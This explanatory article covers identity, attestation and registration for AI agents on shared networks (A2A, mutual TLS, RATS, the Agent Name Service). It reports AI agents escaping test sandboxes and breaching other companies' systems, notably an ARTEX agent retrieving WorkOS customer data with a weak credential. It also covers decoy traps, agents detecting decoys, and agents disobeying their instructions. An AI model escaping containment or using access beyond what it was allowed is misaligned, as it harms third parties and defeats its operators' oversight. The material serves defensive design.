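# Attestation and registration of AI agents that join a shared communication mesh

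## What admitting an AI agent to a shared network involves

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and take actions, including sending messages to other agents. A mesh is a shared network in which agents find one another and communicate directly, under common rules of admission. Agents on a mesh often have different operators, the people or organisations that run them and are responsible for them. Before a new agent sends its first message, somebody has to establish who operates it, what software it runs and whether it should be admitted. Somebody also needs to be able to remove it later.

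Companies already connect agents in this way, mostly over the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google published in April 2025 and soon gave to the Linux Foundation. The first stable version came out in March 2026. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), an announcement from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project. Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant built into its phones, and the agents inside apps, and Tencent is connecting WeChat so that a user can start a call by asking an assistant. Tyson Foods and Gordon Food Service were building agents that share product data and sales leads, according to *Announcing a complete developer toolkit for scaling A2A agents on Google Cloud* (Surapaneni and Stephens, 2025). These accounts come from A2A's promoters, so they are better evidence that such connections exist than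 that they are safe.

### One exchange, and the card that starts it

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) gives an example in which one company's planning agent requests a driving route from a vendor's agent it has not dealt with before. The planner first fetches the vendor's agent card, a file at a fixed path on the vendor's web domain in which the agent describes its own name, abilities and address. The card lists one or more addresses in order of preference, and the planner takes the first one whose message format it supports. It then sends its request (Mountain View to San Francisco airport, no tolls) with a credential in the header. The vendor's agent opens a task, gives it an ID and reports its progress from "submitted" to "working" to "completed". It returns the finished route attached to the task.

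The planner sees the card, the task ID and the changes of state. The vendor's model, tools, memory and plan stay hidden, which suits a vendor with trade secrets but leaves the planner with little information beyond what the vendor chose to write in the card.

An agent may have to disclose very little about itself to join a shared network. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of the A2A protocol, requires an agent card to give the agent's name, description, version, addresses, capabilities, input and output formats, and a list of skills in free text. The name of the organisation behind the agent and a signature are optional. No standard field identifies the model, the instructions or the code, and a card can be valid even if the name is invented and the skills are exaggerated.

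A card can also list the login methods that callers may use, but never the credentials themselves. Red Hat (2025) explains that a calling agent gets its credentials through a separate process outside A2A. The messages don't carry identity either, because A2A's guidance from before version 1.0 leaves that to the underlying connection. A2A also has no standard registry to record which agents are registered and their current status, as Ghumare notes in the second part of the guide. The protocol therefore covers what happens once two agents have a reason to deal with each other, and whoever runs the mesh has to build everything before that point.

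### Who is this? Keys, certificates and mutual TLS

Nearly every admission scheme starts with a key pair, which consists of two mathematically linked numbers. The agent keeps the private key secret and can share the public key with anyone. It can use the private key to compute a signature over any piece of data. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the data has changed. Deriving the private key from the public key is infeasible in practice.

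Signed agent cards apply this directly. The same card can be written with its fields in a different order or with different spacing, so the signer first converts it to one fixed form and signs that. The signature's header identifies the key and gives a place to fetch it. The Agentic AI Foundation calls the result "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare described it more carefully on the foundation's site two weeks later, writing that a valid signature shows that nobody has tampered with the card, but that the reader must still decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

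Ghumare has the better of this. A fraudster can generate a key pair in a second, sign a card with it and publish the public key next to the card, and the signature will check out. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, makes the same point about agents that generate their own keys: the other side has no basis for accepting the claim. (Sharif's text is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not endorsed it.)

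The key has to be tied to a name that is recognized outside the machine. This is done with a certificate, a statement signed by a certificate authority (CA) that binds a public key to a name. A peer that already holds the CA's public key can check any certificate from that CA, even if it has never encountered the holder before.

Issuing a certificate involves two jobs that are worth keeping separate even when one organisation does both. The registration authority (RA) checks an applicant's claims before the agent receives a credential. For the route vendor, that might mean confirming that the company exists, that it controls the web domain in the agent's name, and that the person applying has the right to speak for it. The CA then signs what the RA has approved. One reason for the split is that anyone who steals the CA's private key can produce certificates in any name, so that key belongs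 on an isolated machine that does almost nothing except sign. The other is that the two jobs fail in different ways. Signing is a mathematical operation, while checking requires judgement about the outside world, and if the RA gets it wrong, the CA will issue a validly signed certificate for a false name.

Certificates carry an expiry date. If an agent proves untrustworthy before then, the issuing authority can revoke its certificate, but revocation works only if peers check a certificate's current status before accepting it. Some authorities also record every certificate in a public log, where outsiders can spot any that should not have been issued.

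Certificates are public, so anyone can copy one and present it. An agent must therefore also prove that it has the matching private key, usually through mutual TLS. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. It is designed to prevent "eavesdropping, tampering, and message forgery" (RFC Editor, *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, 2026). On most websites, only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, as defined in the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it has the private key.

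The proof is a challenge and response. Suppose the planner's agent calls and the vendor's agent wants to know who it is:

1. The vendor's agent picks a random number that it has never used before, a nonce, and sends it over.
2. The planner's agent signs the nonce with its private key and returns the signature along with its certificate.
3. The vendor's agent checks that a CA it trusts signed the certificate, and that the certificate is still in force.
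4. It takes the public key out of the certificate and checks the signature on the nonce.

If every check passes, the caller holds the private key that the CA tied to that name. An eavesdropper can't reuse a recording of the exchange, because the next nonce will be different. The planner's agent then tests the vendor's agent in the same way. In real TLS, the client sends its certificate and then a signature over a digest of the conversation so far. That conversation includes fresh random values from both sides, so there is no separate nonce message. The IETF's *Client-Cert HTTP Header Field* describes this proof of possession.

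A2A permits mutual TLS but does not require it. Mutual TLS is one of five login methods that a card can list. Another is an API key, a secret string that works for whoever sends it. If several agents share a key, the receiver cannot tell which of them is calling. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

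### What is it running? The roles in attestation

An intruder who replaces the vendor's program but leaves the private key in place will still pass every challenge. To detect the replacement, a peer needs attestation, which is signed evidence, checkable by someone else, about what a machine or program is. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, IETF RFC 9334) provides the common vocabulary. It is an informational document, not an internet standard, and it defines roles but does not specify protocols.

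In RFC 9334, the vendor's server is the attester. A protected component inside it computes and signs a hash of the agent's program, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The signed hash is the evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the fingerprints of approved software, which the software's maker typically supplies. It then sends a signed result to the relying party, in this case the planner's company or the mesh's gateway, which decides what to allow. An endorser, usually the hardware maker, vouches that the protected component computes hashes correctly and guards its signing key.

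The program must not measure itself, since a doctored program could simply report the fingerprint of the clean one. Birkholz and colleagues describe a cascade instead. When a machine starts, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the core of the operating system, and that core can go on to measure an application, each before it hands over control. The first link has nothing beneath it to measure it, so the verifier has to take it on the endorser's word. (Enclaves, sealed areas within a processor, are one place to put the protected component.)

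The verifier's result can reach a peer in two ways. In the passport model, the agent sends its evidence to the verifier once, receives a signed result and shows that result to every peer it meets. In the background-check model, the agent gives its evidence to the peer, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer. The passport model saves a great deal of traffic on a busy mesh, but it lets peers rely on a result that may be out of date.

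Attestation evidence can be out of date even when its signature is new. The verifier can send a nonce for the attester to sign along with its evidence, as in the login above, which shows that the signature is recent. But the measurement may still date from when the machine started, perhaps weeks earlier. Even a current result describes a state that can change a second later, and Birkholz and colleagues say the aim is only to narrow this gap to something the relying party will accept. They also warn against admitting a machine just because its attestation result is clean. A company may want only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer.

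### Is it behaving? Why agents are harder than ordinary programs

Admission involves three separate questions: who the agent is, what it is running, and whether it is behaving properly. Certificates and mutual TLS address the first, and attestation addresses the second. Sharif divides the problem into five layers and treats permission as a separate question, but agrees that deciding whether to trust an agent in the future has to take into account its history as well as its credentials.

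For an ordinary program, a good answer to the second question also answers much of the third. If a payroll program's fingerprint matches the version that an auditor reviewed, it will do more or less what the auditor saw it do. That inference is much weaker for an agent, because its behaviour depends on its model, the written instructions that set its role, and the tools it can use, all of which can change while its name and key stay the same. The route vendor could pass every check on Monday, then add a line to the instructions on Tuesday telling the agent to favour a partner's toll roads. If the instructions are outside the measured program, the certificate will still be valid and the fingerprint will still match.

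Otsuka and colleagues attribute this partly to confusion between levels of identity. They distinguish the model (its trained weights), the agent (its instructions, persona and tools), the workload (the particular process now running) and the authority that someone has delegated to it. A credential for the workload, they write, "authenticates the container and not the content". Two further difficulties have no close parallel in older software. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, so knowing exactly what an agent is does not establish what it will do. Anyone who has the weights can also run any number of copies, so without some tie to hardware nobody can show that an agent is the only copy.

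Ordinary programs also read settings files and call outside services, so the difference between them and AI agents is arguably one of degree. A partial fix is to include the agent's instructions, its tool list and a fingerprint of the model's weights in the attestation evidence. RFC 9334 leaves room for this, since evidence may include configuration data. But measurements taken at admission cannot cover text the agent receives later. A message from a peer may contain an instruction that the model follows, even though the program, the model and the key remain unchanged.

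### Five kinds of unwanted agent

Five kinds of agent should be kept off a mesh or removed from it. All five are a concern in each of the nine cases in the following sections.

- An unregistered agent is active on the network without a valid registration. Example: an employee starts an experimental agent on a company server, and it begins sending requests to the route vendor although nobody ever enrolled it.
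- An impostor passes itself off as another agent or as another operator's agent. Example: a fraudster copies the vendor's card, changes only the address, and collects the planner's orders.
- Sybil identities are many identities held by one party that pretends to be many. Example: a hotel owner registers two hundred "independent" review agents, and all of them recommend the same hotel.
- An altered agent is a registered agent whose code, model, instructions or tools have changed since the RA checked it. Example: the vendor swaps in a cheaper model a week after approval and keeps the old name and key.
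- A rogue member is a properly admitted agent that acts against the rules of the mesh, by design, by compromise or by misalignment. Example: the vendor's agent, with a valid certificate and approved software, passes its customers' travel plans to a competitor.

Requiring a certificate keeps out unregistered agents if every member of the mesh refuses calls without one. An impostor fails the challenge and response unless it has stolen a key or fooled the RA. Sybil identities pass the cryptographic checks because each has a genuine key pair. Only an RA can obstruct them at admission, by tying agents to real operators or making each registration take money or effort. Attestation is the natural defence against altered agents, but the change may be an innocent update, and expelling every agent whose fingerprint changes would soon leave the mesh with few members. A rogue member has passed every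 admission check, so the mesh can detect it only by its conduct.

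## An unregistered agent inside WorkOS, October 2026

WorkOS sells login and identity software, including a product for registering AI agents. On 25 October 2026, an agent not registered with the company got into one of its internal tools, and WorkOS took five days to notice. The agent came from outside, unannounced, and at first nobody at WorkOS could say whose it was. The tool was an ordinary web application, not part of a mesh, but any mesh that spans several operators has to expect agents like this.

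### From first access to an owner

Sales staff used the tool to look up customers. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the agent first reached the tool's API, which lets other programs query it, on 25 October and retrieved records in bulk on 30 October. An employee then noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system, and the company traced the queries back to the tool, but by then the bulk retrieval had ended. WorkOS cut the tool off from the internet the same day.

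The exposed data included business contact details, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls and customers' Slack conversations. At least 3,000 companies use WorkOS, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), and WorkOS has not said how many of them the incident affected.

WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the first public notice, was published on 2 November. By then the company had recognised the use of an "AI-assisted offensive security framework", but it had not named an owner. A security researcher then wrote to the company and accepted responsibility. The researcher had been running benchmark tests with ARTEX, a framework in which AI agents plan and carry out attacks on computer systems to find their weaknesses, and an agent had escaped its isolated test environment. The researcher gave WorkOS request details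 and timestamps, which the company and an outside forensics firm matched against the logs.

That match makes the attribution fairly secure. Other details depend on the researcher's word, including that the agent's contact with WorkOS was unintended and that the researcher deleted the data without sharing it. Bot Mutiny notes that neither side has publicly explained how the agent got out.

### The four gaps

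WorkOS names four gaps in the tool's protection:

- The tool was reachable from the internet, although only staff should have been able to reach it.
- It accepted a weak credential that developers had meant for use on their own machines. The credential was predictable, so the agent could log in.
- It set no limit on how fast a caller could request records.
- Monitoring missed the agent from 25 October until an employee noticed the load five days later.

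The company had already moved most of its internal tools, but not this one, to a newer platform with stronger basic controls. Closing either of the first two gaps would probably have kept the agent out. The third gap affected how much the agent could take, and the fourth affected how long it went unnoticed. A person with a simple script could have used the same four gaps.

### Would registration have helped?

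CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, a post from 10 November, argues that the agent "carried nothing that said who answered for it". It says two proposals for naming agents, one of them the Agent Name Service, aim to close this gap. The post acknowledges that companies in the domain-name business stand to profit from selling the names. Its argument covers both refusing agents that carry no identity and tracing agents to their owners, but registration is much better at refusing them.

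A mesh where every service requires a certificate and proof of the private key would have refused this agent, unless it had brought a valid key of its own. The WorkOS tool did require a credential, but it accepted one that was easy to guess. A long random password would also have kept the agent out. The main advantage of certificates is that nobody can guess a private key. They don't protect a service that doesn't yet require them, and this tool was still due to move to the newer platform.

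Tracing the agent to the researcher is harder. Even if the researcher had registered it with an authority that WorkOS trusted, the certificate would have identified the researcher only if the agent had presented it. An agent that breaks out of its test environment may leave its key behind or log in as somebody else, and this one got into the tool with WorkOS's own credential. An operator could keep the key in a gateway outside the agent and let no traffic leave without it, but an escaped agent has by definition got past some of its operator's controls.

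Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, had already been in the same position. It detected an intrusion on 16 July and knew that an autonomous system was responsible, but not whose, according to HCAMag's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing*. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the system was its own. Its models had broken out of an internal evaluation and used exposed credentials on their way to Hugging Face's database, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models breached other companies' systems during misconfigured tests, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Discloses Fourth AI Hacking Incident Involving Claude Opus 4.6* (2026).

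At both WorkOS and Hugging Face, the owner came forward within a week of the discovery. A registry could at best have identified the owner a few days sooner. Few companies expect to be able to trace an agent themselves. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports that only 26% of 300 enterprise leaders surveyed in February were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. The survey came from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud and so benefits from such worries.

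Registration is also easier when owners are honest. A GitHub user published ARTEX on 26 July 2026 for authorised security testing, and attackers were using it within weeks (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*). Its author later withdrew the source code, but other users had already made more than 12,000 copies. A group linked to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Operators like these have no reason to register, and would give a false name if a mesh required it. Microsoft also saw attackers use ARTEX to collect leaked credentials and log in with the ones that still worked. These impostors don't need to register, because the credentials get them through a gate that stops unregistered agents.

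Registration might even have made the researcher's agent harder to spot. If the agent had belonged to the same mesh as WorkOS and escaped with its key, it would have passed the certificate check as a rogue member. A certificate requirement also doesn't by itself guard against Sybil identities or altered agents.

Tracing has a drawback for honest users too, because it ties an agent's actions to a person. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes agent identification as a recurring challenge at the IETF's November meeting and asks what it would mean for the people the agents act for.

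### Refusing strangers and checking the registry

The easiest defence against unregistered agents is to refuse every connection from an unknown caller. WorkOS did a version of this on 31 October, when it blocked internet access to all its internally developed tools. Refusal also helps detect unregistered agents if the gateway logs each failed attempt, since repeated attempts reveal the caller's presence.

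Refusing unidentified agents does little harm on a closed mesh, where every member has had to enrol anyway, but it would badly hurt a public website. Stojan reports that Arkose judged 77.4% of the agent sessions it observed to be legitimate, and that 97.7% of those carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. The first figure depends on the accuracy of Arkose's own classifier. Even so, a shop that turned away every unidentified agent would lose nearly all the customers who use agents.

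Refusing unregistered agents at the gate also doesn't stop those that never try to join the mesh, such as a script that an employee runs on a laptop and that connects only to an AI provider. To find these, a company can use network traffic to list everything that behaves like an agent, remove the registered ones, and investigate the rest. The list is hard to make. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that a network monitor detects a connection to an AI provider but not the program that opened it. An unapproved script and an approved application that use the same provider therefore look identical. The monitor also misses laptops that are away from the office, and models that run entirely on the user's machine send no outside traffic. Commercial monitors match traffic against a catalogue of applications. Microsoft's lists more than 31,000, but a home-made agent isn't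 in any catalogue.

Unregistered agents are easier to detect in a mesh with mutual TLS, at least in the mesh's own traffic, because each connection comes with a certificate that the gateway can look up.

### Scanning for agents that staff have set up

The alternative is to look for agents on the machines. Canale and Soulis built an open-source scanner for Windows, Agent Detector, and tested it in November 2026. It checks which programs are connected to known AI services and whether those programs also run system commands. It also reads configuration files and lists of installed software.

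Both halves of that check matter because many ordinary programs, including installers and code editors, hold a connection open and run commands. Canale and Soulis wrote three "behavioural twins", copies of their test agents that contacted a non-AI service instead of a model. Two simple rules based on behaviour alone flagged four of the nine harmless programs, including all three twins. Agent Detector flagged none of the nine because it also checked which service each program contacted.

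| What Canale and Soulis tested | What Agent Detector did |
|---|---|
| 12 synthetic agents, scanned within seconds of starting, in five runs | Found all 12 in most runs, though two of them in only three runs out of five |
| One agent that connected on and off, scanned 40 times at random moments | Found it 15 times |
| An agent that ran for five seconds and had stopped before the scan | Missed it |
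| An agent inside a virtual machine | Missed it |
| An agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay | Missed it |

The perfect score in the first row overstates how well the scanner works. Its makers ran the test on one workstation, with agents they had written to be easy to detect, and they had corrected the scanner after earlier runs of the same test. The intermittent agent is closer to real use. If it kept up that pattern for a working day, eight hourly scans would all miss it only about 2% of the time, assuming each scan independently had a 15 in 40 chance of detecting it. An agent that runs for a few seconds a day could go undetected for months.

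Canale and Soulis also cite a study in which a vendor of AI discovery tools found that its customers' security teams see roughly a third of the AI their organisations actually use. The vendor has a commercial interest in this finding, and the figure covers only companies that had already sought such a tool.

When a scan does find an agent, its owner is usually a colleague who wanted to get work done faster. Agent Detector shows the user a notice of the company's AI policy, which they have to acknowledge, but doesn't block the program. On a mesh, the natural next step would be to invite the user to register the agent and to remove it if they decline.

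### Decoys

A decoy is a fake service, file or credential that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, so any contact with it is suspicious. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested how well decoys work against AI agents. The target was a mock database with a page that exposed a working key. The attacking agent stole the records in all 20 sessions with that page. In another 20 sessions without the page, it stole nothing. In a third set of 20, a decoy key replaced the real one, and any client that used it lost access. The agent again stole nothing, and the system identified it and cut it off in 19 of those sessions.

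So all the prevention came from closing the weakness, and the decoy added detection. Placement also mattered. In two earlier sessions with a different model, Ghifiardi had put the decoys beside a genuine weakness, and the agent ignored them and took the real key. WorkOS's development credential would have made a good decoy. If it had opened nothing and raised an alarm, the company could have been alerted on 25 October.

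Ghifiardi, an independent researcher, used one mock target and two small models, so the rates may not carry over to stronger agents. The traps can also catch legitimate agents, which is a problem for any mesh. In another experiment, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key came across a planted key, preferred it and lost its access. Such traps assume that honest users follow their instructions, which AI agents don't always do. Ghifiardi therefore recommends limited, reversible responses, such as the 15-minute suspension used in the tests.

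Decoys can also gather information about an intruder. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes fake services that release a supposed secret only after the agent has filled in forms and written short texts. From the answers, the researchers' system picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. It also identified the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, in 92% of runs with four candidates. These results show what is attacking but not who sent it, and WorkOS had the same gap in its knowledge on 2 November. Thousands of copies of ARTEX are in circulation, so recognising the tool hardly narrows down the owner. Agents can also learn to spot decoys. The paper cites a testing agent that identified open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its instructions included clues, against 19% without them.

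### Alarms on volume

The agent at WorkOS was discovered only because a person happened to notice how many records it had retrieved. An automatic alarm on the number of records per caller would have alerted staff while the bulk retrieval was still under way, and a rate limit would have slowed the retrieval. Neither would necessarily have caught the first access five days earlier. Operators can also monitor retrieval volume among admitted agents, as one of several signs of a rogue member.

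The alarm also has to trigger a block automatically. Zorz reports a case, described by Microsoft, in which an ARTEX agent went from searching for leaked credentials to stealing data in five minutes. Few security teams can read an alert and act on it that fast. WorkOS is now adding alerts for unusual access patterns, according to Bot Mutiny. Since 3 November, WorkOS has also regularly run ARTEX against its own internet-facing systems to find exposed tools before someone else's agent does.

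## The Agent Name Service: registration by domain name

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is one of the two naming proposals that CircleID discussed after the WorkOS incident. It ties an agent's identity to a domain name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. The agent's operator proves to a registration authority that it controls the domain. The authority then issues a certificate for the agent and records the registration in a public log.

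*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), the paper that introduced the scheme, made the authority responsible for validating the legal entity behind each applicant. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) also submitted the design to the IETF as a draft, which lapsed that November. Its replacement, *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), has a new lead author from GoDaddy, a company that sells domain names. This version requires proof of control over a domain and makes the operator's legal identity optional. Software can complete the whole registration without human help, but a fraudster who owns a domain can also register.

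### One agent's registration

Courtney and colleagues use the example of a customer-support agent at support.example.com, now at version 1.5.0. Its full ANS name is ans://v1.5.0.support.example.com. The domain stays the same for as long as the agent exists, while the version number goes up with every change to its software or configuration. Registration takes six steps:

1. The operator sends the RA the domain, the version number, a display name and at least one address where the agent accepts calls. It also sends a certificate signing request, a file that contains the agent's public key. The private key stays with the operator.
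2. The RA tests whether the operator controls the domain. It uses ACME, a protocol that many websites already use to get certificates automatically. The RA issues a random value, and the operator has to publish it in a DNS record under the domain or in a file on the domain's web server.
3. The RA obtains two certificates, one for the domain and one for the numbered version.
4. The RA signs a record of the registration and submits it to the transparency log, which seals it. Nobody can remove the entry after that.
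5. The RA sends the operator the certificates and the text of several DNS records.
6. The operator publishes those records. One gives the location of the agent's card, another gives the address of its log entry, and a third holds a fingerprint of the domain's certificate. The agent is now active.

Courtney and colleagues are inconsistent about the order of the last three steps. Elsewhere in the draft, the agent first waits for the RA to check its DNS records, and if the operator cancels during the wait, nothing is logged. That order seems better, since otherwise the log would fill up with agents that never went live. GoDaddy's open-source implementation, *ans* (2026), also logs the registration only after the DNS check.

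The first certificate, the server certificate, comes from a public CA of the kind web browsers trust. It contains only the domain, so it can stay in place when the version changes. The second, the identity certificate, contains the full ANS name with its version number. Industry rules forbid public CAs to put that kind of name in a server certificate, so a private CA has to issue the identity certificate. Peers have to install the private CA's root certificate before they can check any identity certificate, which is an obstacle for a scheme meant to work between strangers.

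When two registered agents connect over mutual TLS, the caller presents its identity certificate and the receiver presents its server certificate. The receiver learns the caller's domain and version, but the caller learns only the receiver's domain. To confirm the receiver's version, the caller has to look up the receiver's log entry and check that the fingerprint there matches the server certificate.

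Each new version needs its own registration, even for a one-line fix. The developer would have to generate keys, request a certificate, wait for validation and update DNS, so the project supplies a software kit that does all this with one command. The old version stays active until the operator revokes it. An operator who withdraws a faulty release and returns to earlier code must also register that code under a new version number, such as 1.0.2. The same code can therefore have two version numbers, because each number identifies a registration rather than the code itself.

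### What the registration authority checks

Courtney and colleagues call the minimum for registration "intentionally low", and most of what a cautious business partner would want to know is optional. The RA must validate the signing request and confirm that the applicant controls the domain. If the applicant has listed files that describe the agent's interfaces, the RA downloads them and checks their hashes. It also checks for DNSSEC, a system of signatures that protects DNS records against forgery, but only issues a warning if DNSSEC is missing.

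| Item | Status | What a peer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain, version, address and signing request | Required | Somebody who controlled the domain registered this version |
| Server certificate with organisation or extended validation | Optional | A public CA checked the legal identity of the organisation |
| Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) | Optional | Which legal organisation the operator claims to be |
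| Description of the agent, stored as a hash | Optional | Whether the published card has changed since registration |
| Audit reports | Optional | An outside auditor reviewed the operator's controls |
| Software inventory | Optional | Which components the program contains, according to whoever wrote the list |
| Log receipt attached to the agent's card | Optional | The log contains the registration, even if the peer can't reach the log |

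An LEI is a 20-character code that identifies a company in financial transactions. LEIs are public, so a fraudster can copy one into a registration form. Without a separate check of the organisation's identity, an LEI is no better evidence of who the applicant is than a name typed into an agent card. Courtney and colleagues mention such a check "when applicable", but do not specify how the RA should confirm that an applicant is the company whose LEI it entered.

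Audit reports and software inventories have a similar weakness. The operator links to them from its card and includes a hash so that readers can detect a swapped file, but the RA does not assess their contents. In the draft's example, an outside auditor issued the audit report, but the operator issued the software inventory itself.

The operator is harder to identify when a hosting company registers an agent for a customer. The RA assigns each registrant a provider ID, which identifies whoever controls the domain. In this case, the provider ID identifies the hosting company and the LEI identifies the customer. The customer can add a signed statement authorizing the company to register on its behalf, but this too is optional.

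The RA never examines the agent's model, instructions or training, and it does not test whether the program on the server is the one the operator registered. Courtney and colleagues leave auditors to judge the quality of an operator's management, and independent scoring services to judge the agent's behaviour by tracking completed transactions and disputes. According to the project's website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, ANS establishes identity, and applications still decide what a peer may do.

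### The transparency log

ANS requires the RA to enter each registration in a public log, so that outsiders can spot false ones. The log's operator can add entries but can't change or delete one without being caught, because the entries form a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes.

For example, a log with eight entries hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats this to get two, and again to get one, the root. Changing one character in any entry changes the root. The log's operator regularly signs a checkpoint, which contains the root and the number of entries.

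Suppose a peer wants proof that entry 3 is in the log. It doesn't need the other seven entries, only three hashes:

- The hash of entry 4, which the peer combines with its own hash of entry 3.
- The joint hash of entries 1 and 2, which brings the peer to the hash of the first four entries.
- The joint hash of entries 5 to 8, which brings it to the root.

If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. To fake this inclusion proof, the log's operator would need to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, which is infeasible in practice.

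Each hash in the proof doubles the number of entries covered, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. The proof for a log with *n* entries therefore needs about log₂(*n*) hashes, rounded up. For a billion entries that is 30, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so the proof fits in 960 bytes.

A second kind of proof, a consistency proof, shows that the log at a later checkpoint contains everything in the log at an earlier one. The operator could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different people. Courtney and colleagues defend against this by publishing each root on a distributed ledger that the operator does not control. Everyone can then compare the root they received with the published one, and the ledger's timestamp prevents the operator from backdating entries.

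The log can still contain false entries. If an attacker takes over a company's DNS account and registers an agent under its domain, the log will preserve that registration like any other. The company can find the false entry only if it regularly searches the log for its own domain.

### Bronze, Silver and Gold

ANS defines three levels of verification. They describe what a caller has checked, not how trustworthy the agent is, so two callers can verify the same agent to different levels.

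At Bronze, the caller checks the server certificate as a web browser does. At Silver, it also compares the certificate with the fingerprint in the agent's DNS records, a method called DANE. At Gold, it also checks the transparency log.

Suppose an attacker tricks a public CA into issuing a certificate for support.example.com. A caller at Bronze would accept the certificate, but a caller at Silver would notice that it doesn't match the fingerprint in DNS. If the attacker had also taken over the domain's DNS, it could replace the fingerprint, but a caller at Gold would still find the original in the log. The attacker could then register the agent again under the stolen domain, since it can now pass the RA's test. That would defeat Gold as well, although it would leave a public entry for the real owner to find.

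Silver and Gold also depend on services that may be unavailable. DANE works only if the domain has DNSSEC, so an agent whose domain lacks it can register, but callers can't verify it at Silver or Gold. If the log is unreachable, the caller falls back to Silver and records the downgrade. An attacker who can block a caller's access to the log can therefore remove the check that Gold adds. For a large transfer, a payment agent would do better to wait than to accept Silver.

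*Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (2026), a paper on using DNS to find agents, points out that ANS spreads its information over several DNS records and other files, which the caller has to fetch and combine. An agent that makes thousands of short calls to new peers might well skip the higher levels just to avoid these lookups.

### Monitoring, suppression and revocation

After registration, the Agent Integrity Monitor compares the agent's live records with the sealed ones. It looks up the DNS records and, if the operator has published a card for the agent, downloads the card and checks its hash. In an example from Courtney and colleagues, a DNS record that should point to the support agent's card points to a file on a malicious site. The monitor has to distinguish a mismatch like this from a temporarily unreachable server, which it tries again later. The target for detecting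 a DNS change is 24 hours, which is long enough for an attacker to redirect many calls.

A dishonest monitor could try to get a competitor's agent removed, so monitors can only publish signed findings, with evidence. The RA must not act on a report from only one monitor. Once it has a quorum of reports, it must check the mismatch itself against the log. Courtney and colleagues do not say how large a quorum should be beyond that minimum, or how the RA would know that two monitors have different owners. One company could run several monitors under different names. The RA's own check would still reject a false report, and seems to be the more important protection. The quorum rule also delays the response when only one monitor has noticed a real attack.

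If the RA confirms the mismatch, it first suppresses the agent by publishing an event in the log. Directories that follow the log then drop the agent from their search results. Suppression is reversible, so a company that made a mistake in its DNS settings can correct it and have the agent listed again. The agent's certificates remain valid in the meantime, so a peer that already has the agent's address and checks only certificates will continue to deal with it.

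Revocation is permanent. It invalidates the certificates and adds a final entry to the log, and the RA lists the DNS records to remove. An operator can request revocation when it retires an agent. The RA must also revoke a registration when control of the domain changes. It can detect this when it repeats the domain test at each renewal and version change, when the monitor finds a change in the public record of who holds the domain, or when a new provider tries to register an agent at an address that already has one.

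That last rule protects a domain's buyer from the previous owner's agents and stops the buyer from inheriting their reputation. But someone who briefly hijacks a domain can also pass the domain test and register a new version, and the RA must then revoke the rightful owner's registration. The owner can register again after recovering the domain, but cannot restore the old registration. The RA would do better to suppress both registrations until it has established who owns the domain.

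The private CA should update its revocation records within five minutes. Callers can check a log receipt offline if it is attached to a card, but the receipt proves only that the log recorded a registration at some point, perhaps before a revocation. GoDaddy's implementation therefore also issues status tokens, signed statements of an agent's current status that expire after an hour.

### The look-alike supplier

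Courtney and colleagues open their draft with two examples of what can go wrong. In the first, somebody tells a company's payment agent to send $50,000 to an agent that issues invoices for a supplier. An attacker has registered a look-alike domain, payments-supplier.example.com, and obtained a valid web certificate for it. The payment agent has to decide whether the invoicing agent belongs to the supplier.

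Basic ANS registration does not help against a look-alike domain. The attacker controls the domain, so it passes the RA's test and receives both certificates, and the RA seals the registration in the log. If the attacker also turns on DNSSEC and publishes the right records, every check the payment agent can run, up to Gold, will succeed. The checks correctly show that the invoicing agent belongs to the owner of payments-supplier.example.com, but they don't reveal that this owner is an attacker.

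Validating the organisation is an optional check that addresses this example. A public CA issues an organisation-validated certificate only after it has checked the applicant's legal identity, and the certificate includes the organisation's name. The attacker would have to convince the CA that it was the supplier. An LEI verified by the RA would serve the same purpose and identify the company more precisely, because companies in different countries can share a name but not an LEI.

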